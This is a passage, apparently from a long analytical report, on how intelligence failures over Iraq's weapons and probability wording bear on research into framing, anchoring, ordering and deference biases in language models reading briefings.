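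However, this calculation treats the official's starting belief and the content of the briefing as independent, and they weren't. Analysts believed Curveball partly because he told them what they expected to hear. When satellite images showed a wall across the route he said the mobile trailers took, they speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary structure to deceive them. A CIA memorandum for a senior policymaker cited "years of fruitless searches" as a sign that the production units were well hidden.

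The briefings therefore presented much of the analysts' prior belief as secret evidence. An official who already shared that belief, and became more confident after reading them, was counting it twice. The commission similarly thought that an Estimate based openly on Iraq's past behaviour would still have been wrong, but "far more defensible".

Inquiries can trace a faulty sentence through a real institution, from the informant to the page, but they can't rerun the decision with a better report. The commission had no authority to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence, and Butler's committee could only suggest what readers of the dossier might have thought. It noted that people had found the dossier cautious, "and even dull", when it first appeared, which is some reason to doubt that leaving out the caveats had much effect on public opinion at the time.

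Governments set up inquiries after failures, so an exaggerated headline is unlikely to be investigated if the threat turns out to be real. The commission did examine Libya, where the agencies had judged the nuclear and chemical programmes correctly. But both inquiries began with a known error, so they cannot show how often such faults mislead people.

### Putting numbers on words

Intelligence officers had known for decades that readers misunderstood their language. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent (1964) recalled a CIA-led estimate of March 1951 that called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Kent, who had helped to write it, put the odds at about 65:35 in favour of an attack. A senior State Department official was startled to hear this because he had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the sentence what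 odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20:80 to 80:20.

Kent and a colleague tried to define eleven terms, decided that the distinctions were too fine for the evidence, and settled on five. The scale in the ODNI's directive on analytic standards has seven:

| Directive's term | Directive's range | Kent's nearest term | Kent's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 87–99% |
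| Very likely | 80–95% | None | |
| Likely | 55–80% | Probable | 63–87% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Chances about even | 40–60% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Probably not | 20–40% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | None | |
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Almost certainly not | 2–12% |

The two scales differ in places. Kent treated "highly probable" as a synonym for "almost certain", but in the directive it means 80 to 95 percent. Kent's scale also has gaps, such as having no term for a 15 percent chance.

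Kent wanted analysts to reserve "possible" for cases where they couldn't estimate the odds at all, and never to modify it with words such as "serious". Some colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought this gave language a false precision. They also pointed out that many readers were poets too and would miss a careful writer's meaning. Kent admitted that they had a point, and the CIA never adopted his table as a standard. *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark's report on a CIA survey from the same period, found general agreement about what "probable" and a few equivalents meant but much disagreement about other expressions.

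### Rules adopted after Iraq

The National Intelligence University traces the current American rules to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the Iraq Estimate. In 2004 Congress required the agencies to evaluate whether their reports properly expressed uncertainty, and the first version of the directive followed in 2007.

Several of the directive's rules correspond to faults the commission found. The ODNI asks analysts to describe a source's access, motives and possible bias, and encourages them to explain which sources matter most to the main judgments. Such an explanation would have exposed the dependence on Curveball. The ODNI also asks analysts to separate evidence from assumptions, explain what follows if an assumption proves wrong, and acknowledge significant contrary information.

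Under other rules, analysts should assess plausible alternative explanations, especially when the uncertainty is large, and should tell readers about significant differences between agencies. Analysts who followed these rules would have set out both views of the aluminium tubes and might have asked whether Saddam Hussein was bluffing, a question the commission thought nobody had properly considered.

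The directive does less about prominence. It has no specific rule about headlines or repeating old items, and it tells analysts to put a clear main message first. Analysts writing daily reports should mention any change in a judgment, but needn't say when nothing has changed. An agency could therefore follow the directive and still publish a long series of articles based on one source, although proper source descriptions would make this easier to notice.

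In Britain, the Committee of Privy Counsellors recommended that the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC) state serious limitations in the intelligence beside its Key Judgements. *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002*, part of the Chilcot inquiry's report, quotes testimony that the front page of each JIC assessment has since carried a box describing the strengths and weaknesses of the evidence. This seems a sensible response to the dossier, because an official who copies only the first page will now include the warning.

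Dissents and caveats can also make a report less useful. Witnesses told Butler's committee that ministers get little help from a paper that weighs considerations without reaching a conclusion. The JIC's convention was therefore to give its best judgment, although Butler's committee thought the JIC had been right to give none when the evidence was insubstantial.

### Tests of the probability scale

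In *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) gave 1,202 participants probabilities in words, in numbers, or in both, and measured how closely their interpretations matched a standard scale. Numbers alone and words with numbers both produced closer agreement than words alone on all three measures. Both formats also helped participants distinguish low probabilities from high ones.

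A verbal scale loses information even if everyone understands it. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues rounded the percentages in 888,328 forecasts of geopolitical events into groups matching common verbal expressions. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate, even when the groups matched terms recommended to intelligence analysts. Under the directive, for example, 56 percent and 79 percent are both "likely", but the odds differ by a factor of about three, as much as one extra alarming sign contributes in the border example.

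Adding a range to a probability word, as in "likely (55–80 percent)", may help a reader understand one judgment but do little to help the reader combine several. In *Arithmetic computation with probability words and numbers*, Mandel, Dhami and colleagues asked people to calculate with probabilities given as words, single numbers or ranges. People given single numbers were more accurate than people given words, partly because they were more likely to calculate rather than guess. Ranges such as ".70 to .80" gave no advantage over words.

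These experiments test only how probability is expressed. They do not test whether source descriptions, dissents or alternative explanations improve a reader's judgment, though these are the remedies most relevant to the Iraq failures.

It is also unclear how closely analysts follow the scale. In The Cipher Brief, a practitioner who has written and edited thousands of assessments reports that only a tiny percentage used the directive's framework, and calls it restrictive and cumbersome. The practitioner adds that analysts are "quite unlikely" to use it, which the practitioner defines as less than 30 percent of the time, a range that matches none of the directive's seven terms.

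## Experiments that change only the wording

Most experiments on equivalence framing follow a design that Tversky and Kahneman (1981) used in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked 152 people to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Seventy-two percent chose the certain option.

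A different group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under one, 400 people would die. Under the other, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In this group, 22 percent chose the certain option. Both programmes save 200 people on average, so neither choice is a mistake in itself, but a preference that depends on whether the outcomes are described as lives saved or deaths violates the invariance Druckman describes.

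The usual explanation is prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky had published two years earlier. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from some reference point, and they take more risks to avoid a loss than to secure a gain.

Even this pair of questions may not be exactly equivalent. A reader could take "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be, which makes the certain option sound better than it does in the other version. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (Payne, 2025) cites experiments by David Mandel in which the framing effect largely disappeared after he accounted for how people interpret such numbers. The same doubt applies to several of the experiments on language models.

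### The same odds, different advice

Zhang and colleagues applied the method to questions more like those people ask chatbots. They prepared 240 scenarios about health, money, education and careers, and legal disputes, and set the chance of a good outcome at 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent. In one scenario, the user is considering investing $8,000 of $20,000 in savings in a friend's startup. The gain version gives a 60 percent chance that the investment will lead to a positive financial outcome, and the loss version gives a 40 percent chance that it will not.

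Across seven models, the recommendation changed category between the gain and loss versions in 2,153 of 6,644 groups (32.4 percent). It switched directly between yes and no in only 42 groups (0.63 percent).

| Model | Changed category | Reversed between yes and no |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% | 1.98% |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% | 1.47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% | 0.21% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2% | 0.21% |
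| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% | 0.43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% | 0.11% |

Nearly all the changes (98.1 percent) were to or from "uncertain". In 1,301 groups, the model answered "uncertain" to the gain version and "no" to the loss version. In another 681, it answered "yes" to the gain version and "uncertain" to the loss version. Together these make up 92 percent of all the changes, so when the answer changed, mentioning failure almost always made the advice more cautious.

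The models also rated the proposed action as riskier in the loss version, by an average of 0.29 points on the five-point scale. The shift was largest when the odds were poor. It was 0.54 points at a 20 percent chance of success and 0.11 at 80 percent. This may be because the loss version of a poor bet gives a large number for the chance of failure, which makes "an 80 percent chance that it will not" harder to overlook than "a 20 percent chance that it will".

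A move from "uncertain" to "no" could matter because a reader told "no" may stop looking for information, while one told "uncertain" will probably continue. Three people rated 140 pairs of answers without knowing which version had produced which, and found the answers from the loss version somewhat more directive (3.55 against 3.23 out of 5). The raters agreed with one another only moderately, so this is weak evidence that users would notice a difference.

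Random variation explains only a small part of the result. A follow-up tested three of the models on 32 of the scenarios, with more conversational wording. Repeated answers to the same text disagreed 7.1 percent of the time, while answers to the two versions disagreed 34.3 percent of the time. The difference of about 27 percentage points comes from the wording. The follow-up did not include GPT-5, so the amount of random variation in its figure is unknown.

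### Restating the probability in a standard form

Zhang and colleagues tested two remedies in the same follow-up. In one, they told the model to work out both probabilities before answering and to ignore whether the text was positive or negative. This reduced category changes from 34.2 to 22.8 percent.

The other remedy worked much better. It replaced the probability in each version with a standard sentence that gives the chances of both outcomes, such as a 60 percent chance of a positive outcome and a 40 percent chance of no positive outcome. Category changes fell to 6.7 percent, and the difference in risk ratings nearly disappeared.

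This is not very surprising, because the standard sentence is the same whichever version it replaces. The model is in effect reading the same text twice, so its answers should disagree at about the noise-floor rate. The remedy removes the frame before the model reads the report, and doesn't make the model any better at discounting a frame. It is still useful, and apparently more reliable than asking the model to compensate.

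Finding the probabilities to restate is the harder part in practice. They are trivial to find in a template, but a situation report might express the same risk as a failure rate, a count of warning signs or a comparison with last year. Some of these have an obvious standard form. In the border example, a writer could always write "three of the six signs are present and three are absent". A forecast with several possible outcomes, such as a crossing, a long standoff or a withdrawal, has no single complement, so the standard form would have to list every outcome with its probability.

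Consistent advice can still be bad advice, of course, and even the standard sentence has to put one outcome first.

### The dispute over reasoning models

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two of the models that changed category in about a third of groups, are reasoning models. This seems to contradict *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026), which found that reasoning models were insensitive to gain-loss framing.

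Ge and colleagues asked 20 models to choose between pairs of gambles, one of which might be a 70 percent chance of $100. The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models, including GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, nearly always took the gamble with the higher expected payoff, and the order of the gambles had little effect on their choices. Conversational models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, changed their choices with both the order and the frame. They were more sensitive to the frame than the 360 people who faced the same gambles.

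Ge and colleagues conclude from closely related open models that training for mathematical reasoning probably separates the reasoning models from the conversational ones. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct behaved like a conversational model, while its variant trained for mathematics behaved like a reasoning model. Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models showed similar splits. However, the experiment used only three basic pairs of gambles.

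Since Gemini 2.5 Pro appears in both studies, the choice of models cannot fully explain the disagreement. One possible reason is that the two teams define a loss frame differently. Ge and colleagues compare how often a model picks a gamble in the gain version with how often it *rejects* the same gamble in the loss version. That comparison makes sense only if the loss version turns the winnings into losses. A 70 percent chance of winning $100 is better than a certain $60, but a 70 percent chance of losing $100 is worse than a certain loss of $60, so a model that calculates consistently should take the first gamble and reject the second. If so, the facts change along with the wording, and the experiment tests whether a model can follow a change from gains to losses. A model could pass that test and still respond differently to equivalent descriptions of the same outcome.

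Ge and colleagues' gambles also differ from Zhang and colleagues' scenarios in having a value that a model can compute. Zhang and colleagues give a 60 percent chance of "a positive financial outcome" but not how much the investor could make or lose, so a model can't settle the question by calculating the expected payoff.

Payne's experiments give this explanation some support. Payne gave five models stories about business, careers, sport and international crises, each with a safe, a moderate and a high-risk option. The reasoning models (OpenAI's o3 and a version of Claude Sonnet 4 that thinks before answering) were no less sensitive to the frame than the others. Payne then gave o3 and the non-reasoning GPT-4o the same choices in mathematical notation, without the stories. Both answered every time that the options were equally good, and the framing effect disappeared.

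In the crisis stories, o3 worked out the expected values correctly about 85 percent of the time but still took more risk when the story was about losses. Payne reads this as language overriding mathematics. A simpler interpretation is that the calculation could not settle the choice, because Payne had given all three options the same expected value. o3 had to choose on some other basis, and the story was the only one available. If so, reasoning would protect a model from framing only when one option has the highest expected value.

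However, Payne's stories are poor evidence about equivalent wording, because the gain and loss versions describe different situations. In one version of the sports story the game is tied, and in the other the team is losing by 15 points with two minutes left. The models chose the all-out attack 0.8 percent of the time when tied and 85.6 percent of the time when behind, and a human coach might well do the same. The mathematical version is limited for a different reason. In o3's worked answers the decision-maker is indifferent to risk, which leaves nothing for a frame to change.

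The "uncertain" option explains more of the disagreement. Ge and colleagues' models had to choose one of two gambles, whereas Zhang and colleagues' models could answer "uncertain", and almost all the changes in their answers were to or from that option. If only flips between yes and no counted, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have changed its answer in 0.21 percent of groups and GPT-5 in 1.47 percent, and the two studies would hardly disagree.

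The other changes can still matter, because a forced choice can conceal a real shift in how the model evaluates the options. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026), a case study of a decision model called Jev, gives an example. Jev chose the certain option in all 1,000 runs of one scenario, whatever the frame, but the probability it gave for the risky option was 10.7 percentage points lower on average in the loss version.

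A two-way choice does not remove framing effects by itself either. Conversational models show very large framing effects when they must pick between two options, as in the disease problem and similar problems discussed below. The stability that Ge and colleagues found seems to require the combination of a reasoning model, a two-way choice and a computable answer.

The exact prompt matters too. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed category in 32.6 percent of groups with Zhang and colleagues' original templates but in only 14.1 percent with the conversational wording. The second figure comes from a much smaller set of scenarios, so part of the drop may be due to the sample, but a single percentage for Gemini's sensitivity to framing would still be misleading.

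A better test would give the same reasoning models one set of questions in four forms, with and without stated payoffs and with and without an "uncertain" answer. Until someone runs it, the safest conclusion is that reasoning makes models steadier on problems that arithmetic can solve. Situation reports rarely pose such problems, because they tend to give a probability, or a word for one, and leave the reader to judge how bad a crossing or a famine would be. Zhang and colleagues' results are therefore probably the better guide for these reports.

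### Whether more information weakens the frame

A model might pay less attention to how each outcome is worded when it reads a full report than when it reads a two-sentence puzzle, because the report gives it more information. Aadithya Chandramouli and Jeremy Gernand tested this in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*. They modelled four scenarios on the disease problem: an outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. Each scenario had 600 units at stake, a safe option that kept a third of them, and a gamble that kept all or none. Each also had a mirrored version with the opposite frame.

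Before choosing, a model could open some of seven information cards, on subjects such as cost, timing, reliability and the worst case. The limit was two, three or four cards, depending on the condition, and in another condition the model had no cards. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, each model chose the safe option when the text described gains than when it described losses.

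| Model | No cards | Up to 2 cards | Up to 3 cards | Up to 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

Without cards, every model had a large gap, in the same direction as people's. With two cards, every gap was smaller. With more than two, the results varied by model. GPT-4.1's gap almost disappeared, while GPT-4o-mini's grew again and ended up larger than with no cards.

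Chandramouli and Gernand are cautious about why the gaps shrank. A model with no cards answered in one step, but a model with cards first had to choose which to read, so the change in format may explain some of the drop. Most of the details on the cards also counted against the gamble, which gave the model reasons to choose the safe option that were unrelated to the frame. Since the models already chose that option 83 to 100 percent of the time under gain wording, almost any added reason to choose it would narrow the gap.

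A third possibility, which connects this experiment to the standard sentence, is that seeing both frames affected the models' answers. The "Benefits" card described outcomes as kept or saved and the "Worst case" card described them as lost, so a model that opened both saw the facts in both frames, much as it would have with Zhang and colleagues' remedy. The experiment cannot separate the effect of seeing both frames from the effect of the extra information, though a set of cards balanced between the two options would help.

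Chandramouli and Gernand also found that, with cards, almost all of the remaining gap for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o came from one scenario, the outbreak worded as "400 people will die for certain". GPT-4.1 chose the safe option there 73 percent of the time and GPT-4o 66 percent, compared with at least 96.7 percent in every other scenario. Without the outbreak, their gaps were never more than 3 points. The models may have reproduced the familiar human answer to the disease problem from their training data, or they may have reacted to the mention of death. They may also not have treated "200 people are saved" and "400 people will die" as exact complements, for much the same reason that people may not.

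Small changes of wording within a frame also had large effects. Across the original text and two paraphrases, the gap without cards varied by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model. Conclusions drawn from testing a model with one scenario in one wording could therefore depend heavily on the wording chosen.

Longer material seems to weaken framing effects in some models, but it would be unwise to rely on this for a situation report, especially with small models. Chandramouli and Gernand tested no reasoning models, and they switched off Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking step so that all six models would answer directly.

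### Versions that may not be equivalent

Some of the most striking results come from pairs of texts that may not be equivalent. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) asked 82 models to vote in an imaginary scenario where anyone who chooses A survives, but those who choose B survive only if enough other people also choose B. One prompt opens by guaranteeing that those who choose A will live and warns that those who choose B may die. The other describes what happens if most people choose A and if most choose B, and says that "everyone will survive" in the second case.

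The models chose B in 4.3 percent of trials with the first prompt and 68.8 percent with the second. Mistral's models went from never choosing B to always choosing it, while DeepSeek's moved only from 25 to 35 percent.

Wang and Zhang include a table showing that each combination of votes leads to the same survivors in both prompts. This is right except for an exact tie, which the second prompt does not cover. But the prompts differ in what they state explicitly. Readers have to work out for themselves that everybody could survive in the first prompt, and that those who choose A are safe in the second.

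A more serious problem is that the best choice depends on what other people will do. If everyone reads the same prompt, and it makes B sound like the way to save everyone, a reader has some reason to expect others to choose B. Choosing B is then less dangerous, and a vote for A is less likely to leave others to die. The wording is therefore evidence about how others will vote, even though the rules are the same. A purely selfish voter should still choose A, since it is always safe, but a voter who cares about other people could reasonably answer the two prompts differently.

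The 64.5-point difference is too large to dismiss, and most of the models probably did not reason this way. Wang and Zhang found that the share choosing B rose from 0.3 to 25.4 percent in trials with thinking enabled, and from 5.4 to 81.1 percent in the other trials. This is consistent with reasoning reducing the effect without eliminating it. But the comparison was exploratory, and the two sets of trials may also include different models.

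*Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) uses a much looser definition of framing. It has 54,756 questions about 756 cases in law, finance, medicine and robotics, and most of the questions point towards a right or wrong answer. In one case, a person wants to sue a national chain and doesn't know which office to name. A model might have to answer "Is this a courts question?" or "Is this a consumer question?", which have different correct answers. Other questions add a premise, such as the user's dissatisfaction with a store that closed, which draws attention to one part of the case. This is closer to emphasis framing.

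The facts and correct classification of each case stay the same, though, so the results still measure errors. On multiple-choice questions, the nine open models scored 70 to 90 percent when the question named the right answer, 55 to 62 percent when it was neutral, and 48 to 62 percent when it named a wrong one. A leading question from a user can evidently lower accuracy even if the report is neutral.

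Kim and colleagues also report that no model answered all the yes-or-no questions correctly for any case. Even an accurate model would rarely do so. Each case had at least 54 questions, and a model that got each one right 95 percent of the time, with independent errors, would get all 54 right only about 6 percent of the time. The average score is more informative, and it was poor, between 52 and 61 percent, when guessing would give about 50. Some questions in this set are equivalent, such as "Is this a courts question?" and "This is a courts question, right?" The models answered immediately, in a few words, so the results may not apply to reasoning models.

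### How models read words for probability

Intelligence judgments usually include a term such as "likely". Sherman Kent's colleagues disagreed widely about what one such term meant, and the ODNI's scale exists to prevent this. A language model may interpret the term differently from both the analyst and the official scale.

In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to turn eleven probability expressions into numbers from 0 to 100, then compared the answers with averages from 20 earlier studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do and agreed with them almost exactly on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For the expressions in between, the models tended to give higher numbers than people.

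The largest difference was for "possible", which the models put at about 51 percent on average and people at about 37. The human average combines people who take the word to mean a chance close to zero with others who take it to mean a chance close to a half. If a report says that a crossing is "possible", a model that uses 51 percent instead of 37 raises the odds by a factor of about 1.8. This is another reason to follow Kent's advice and keep "possible" out of numerical judgments.

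Asking the models to explain their answers made each model more consistent, but it didn't bring their answers closer to people's or to one another's. It also introduced mistakes. For example, GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, sometimes reversed the scale and gave "impossible" a high probability.

Petridis and colleagues also tested whether a model could translate a number into a word and then, in a separate query, translate the word back. GPT-5.5 missed the original number by 4.5 percentage points on average, Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.6, and Claude Haiku 4.5 by 15. Mistral 7B missed by 27, more than the 25 it would have averaged by answering "50" every time. When one model writes a report and another reads it, a probability may go through the same translation, which would lose a little precision with a large model and nearly all of it with some small ones.

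These tests used words on their own, but in a real report a word is attached to a claim. Petridis and colleagues cite earlier work by Belem and colleagues, who found that models gave the same expression a higher probability for statements they believed than for statements they did not. People do this too, but much less. A model that already expects a crossing may therefore read an analyst's "likely" as 85 percent, while one that doubts it may read the same word as 60 percent. In both cases, the model's own opinion has affected its reading of the analyst's estimate. If the model then combines that estimate with its prior belief, it will count the belief twice, much as officials could when they read briefings on Iraq that reflected their own assumptions.

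The words that models write can also mislead. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compiled a table of the level of confidence people attach to each of 115 expressions, then used it to interpret how models described their confidence in their own answers. The models' wording usually gave some indication of whether an answer was right, but for GPT-4o on a set of school mathematics problems, it predicted correctness worse than chance. Duan and colleagues got better results by building a separate table for each model from its record of right and wrong answers.

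A human reader has no such table, and a model reading another model's report normally doesn't either. The simplest safeguard is to put a number beside the word, which helped people in Mandel and Irwin's experiment. The reader would then not have to guess what "likely" meant, but the writer could still give the number as a 70 percent chance of a crossing or a 30 percent chance that the army stays where it is.

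## Experiments on order, headlines, repetition and stated conclusions

Besides evidence, a briefing often contains a conclusion, such as an earlier assessment, a status line or a score from another system. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested whether models weigh that conclusion against the evidence or simply adopt it when the two disagree.

Shah and colleagues used internet technical standards, whose publisher keeps a record of which document has replaced which. Four models acted as judges of answers already written. Each answer cited a document, and the judge had to notice if a newer one had replaced it. The judge saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, but no sentence stating that one had replaced the other. In most conditions it also saw one line from the record. The researchers had deleted 24 of the 48 replacements from the record,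 so for those documents the line gave no sign of the replacement. The table shows how many of these 24 each judge caught.

| Judge | Texts alone | Line reads "in force" | Line reads "no replacement recorded" | "In force", as an unverified note | "In force", with a warning that the record is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
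| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

The judges did almost as badly with "no replacement recorded", which was true of these documents, as with "in force", which was false. They usually passed the answer without objection, even though they had caught the error before with the same texts. A briefing that reads "no call-up of reservists reported" could have the same effect on a model that also has evidence of a call-up.

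### Whether following the record is an error

The judges had some reason to trust the record. When it was correct, they caught nearly every replaced document and raised fewer false alarms about documents that a newer one had updated but not replaced. GPT-5.5 wrongly objected to 8 of 48 such documents when it had only the texts, and to none when it had the record. Nothing in the prompt suggested that the record had gaps, and Shah and colleagues call trusting it defensible.

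How far to trust it depends on how many replacements it misses. From the texts alone, GPT-5.5 objected to 46 of the 48 replaced documents and 8 of the 48 that were only updated. If the two kinds are equally common, an objection means odds of 46 to 8 that the document has been replaced, or 85 percent. A record that misses half of all replacements, as this one did, should halve those odds:

$$\frac{46}{8}\times\frac{1}{2}\approx 2.9$$

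That is still 74 percent, so the judge should object. The lack of an entry in the record would outweigh the evidence from the texts only if the record missed fewer than about one replacement in six. The judges couldn't know how often the record missed replacements, so much of the blame belongs to whoever supplies a record without describing its gaps.

Deference is a weaker justification in two of the cases, because the newer document's title named the older one, as in "Reclassification of RFC 1142 to Historic". Gemini still passed both answers when the line read "in force".

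With the warning, three judges recovered most of the catches they had lost, but their false alarms returned too. Shah and colleagues suspect that these judges switched from relying on the record to relying on the texts, without weighing one against the other. That may be right, but the calculation above suggests that a judge that did weigh them would also keep objecting if it assumed the record was missing half its entries.

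In a later, exploratory run, the judges could also report that the record and the texts conflicted. Gemini did so for 14 of the 24 documents, and the other three judges for three or fewer. Gemini could therefore often identify a conflict that it had not mentioned when the form had no place for it.

### Earlier scores, labels and reference answers

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of a simpler kind of verdict, an earlier score. Eight models scored 20 texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave an earlier score, which was really a random number below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight models scored the texts lower in this condition. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores fell by 0.71 points on average and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, while those of Llama 3.1 8B hardly changed.

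The models were not told that the earlier scores were random, so lowering their own was not clearly a mistake. But a model that used the earlier score as evidence should lower its own more after a 1 than after a 3.9. On one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1 lowered its score by about 0.64 points whatever the earlier score was. On a summarization task, it lowered its score more after low earlier scores than after high ones.

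Telling GPT-4.1 to ignore the earlier score did not help on the summarization task, where its score fell by 0.46 points with the instruction and 0.43 without. Making it assess each criterion separately increased the drop to 0.63. The instruction worked better on 219 marketing messages that people had sorted into three categories of rule compliance. A wrong earlier label reduced GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76.3 to 68.5 percent, but with the instruction its accuracy was 74.4 percent whether or not it saw the label.

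That experiment shows only the harm from deferring to earlier labels, because all of those labels were wrong. The company's original classifier had labelled about half of the full set of 441 messages correctly, and GPT-4.1 working alone did no better, at about 49 percent. Following the classifier's real labels could therefore have corrected some of GPT-4.1's errors as well as caused new ones.

Models can also ignore a verdict that they should follow. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had 13 models grade answers against a supplied reference answer, then replaced it with a wrong one that the models were still supposed to follow. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5 to 49.8 percent, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6 to 95.3 percent. The problem nearly disappeared when the new reference matched what the model already believed.

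These results are compatible if models tend to reject a verdict when they learned a different answer in training and accept it otherwise. A model can learn a science textbook fact in training but not whether an army moved last night, so accepting a verdict too readily is probably the greater risk with situation reports. This inference rests on quite different tasks, though, and GPT-5's results suggest that newer models may be better at using a source as instructed.

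Even a correct conclusion can make a model's judgments less precise. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested how well models find errors in summaries of news articles. Showing the models the article made their complaints more precise, but adding a correct reference summary beside the article removed 82 percent of that gain. The models may have treated harmless differences from the reference as errors. A reference did help on questions with a single right answer.

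How much a model should defer to an expert also depends on how reliable the expert is. In one part of its benchmark, *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) gave models two sources that disagreed. One had been right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight, which is no better than chance. It then swapped the two records. A careful reader should then switch sides, and GPT-6 Sol always did. Kimi-K2.6's choices moved by 88 percentage points, Claude Opus 4.7's by 33 and GPT-5.4's by 6. Qwen3.8-27B's choices did not move at all, although it identified the more reliable source 99.5 percent of the time when asked directly.

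So a model may have information about which expert has the better record and still not use it. Repeating the relevant facts in the prompt raised the effect for a similar model, Qwen3.5-27B, from 1 to about 26 points. Organizing those facts by source and adding a rule for weighing evidence raised it to 64.

### Headlines

A headline states a conclusion in the most prominent place in a report. The WMD Commission found headlines in the President's Daily Brief that were more alarming than the articles beneath them. The evidence on how models react to such headlines is indirect. The judges in Shah and colleagues' study often followed one short line over two longer texts. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026), a study of emergency triage, found that models kept relying on the patient's opening complaint as more information arrived.

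Both results suggest that an exaggerated headline could affect a model's answers even when the article below it is careful, but neither study tested headlines. A direct test would give a model the same article with an accurate headline, an exaggerated headline and no headline, and compare its answers. Until that is tested, it seems prudent to remove any headline that states a conclusion before a model reads the article, much as the commission proposed for the president.

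### First, middle or last

The effect of order is hard to study because news that comes later in a report may also be more recent, and recent news may deserve more weight. Zhang, Jiang and Lu separated position from recency by varying when an event happened independently of where the report described it. The table shows how far each change moved the models' choices, in percentage points.

| Model | Time of the event | Position in the text |
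|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 99.8 | 0.2 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 87.0 | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 25.3 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2 | 13.8 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 17.0 | 39.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 52.3 | 43.7 |

Position alone had almost no effect on the first three models but a large effect on the last two, in opposite directions. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise found that reasoning models were generally less sensitive than other models to the order of conflicting evidence.

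When the order of evidence affects a model's judgment, the first item often has more influence. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), researchers placed the same piece of evidence first, fourth, seventh or tenth among ten items, with neutral material in the other places. In four set-ups, two using Qwen3 and two using a model called Ibis0, the evidence moved the model's belief more when it came first than when it came later. The comparison averages the three later positions, so it does not show whether evidence in the middle of a report has less effect than evidence at the end.

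*Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) reports that Gemma 4 favoured the first of two conflicting documents in all ten conditions, but the size of the preference varied about fivefold with trivial edits, such as changing "is the system" to "represents our system". By contrast, all the models in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) gave more weight to later evidence on an arithmetic task. There seems to be no general rule for predicting which position will count most.

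Order has a larger effect when a model can stop before it has seen everything. In *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026), models received clinical evidence step by step and could give a diagnosis at any point. Reordering the evidence changed 29 to 53 percent of final outcomes, depending on the model. In some of these cases, the model had stopped before seeing all the evidence. When two runs of the same model had received the same evidence, their outcomes still differed 6 to 21 percent of the time for all but one model, though some of that may be random variation. The exception, Qwen3-8B, usually stopped too early for a reliable estimate.

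Zhang, Jiang and Lu found that restating the facts in the prompt reduced the order effect in Qwen3.5-27B from 42 points to 7. However, adding irrelevant text of similar length also reduced it, to 16 points, and both additions increased the effect in the smaller Qwen3.5-9B. A more general remedy is to give the model the evidence in several orders and average its answers. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) reports that this improved the predictions of both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, though the improvement for Llama was only about a tenth as large.

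Averaging across orders makes sense only if the order carries no information. In a real briefing, the order may show what the writer considers important. That could justify a small change in the reader's judgment, as could the writer's choice of words.

### Repetition and shared sources

Models can count copies of a claim as separate confirmations, the mistake in the border example, even when they can recognize the copies.

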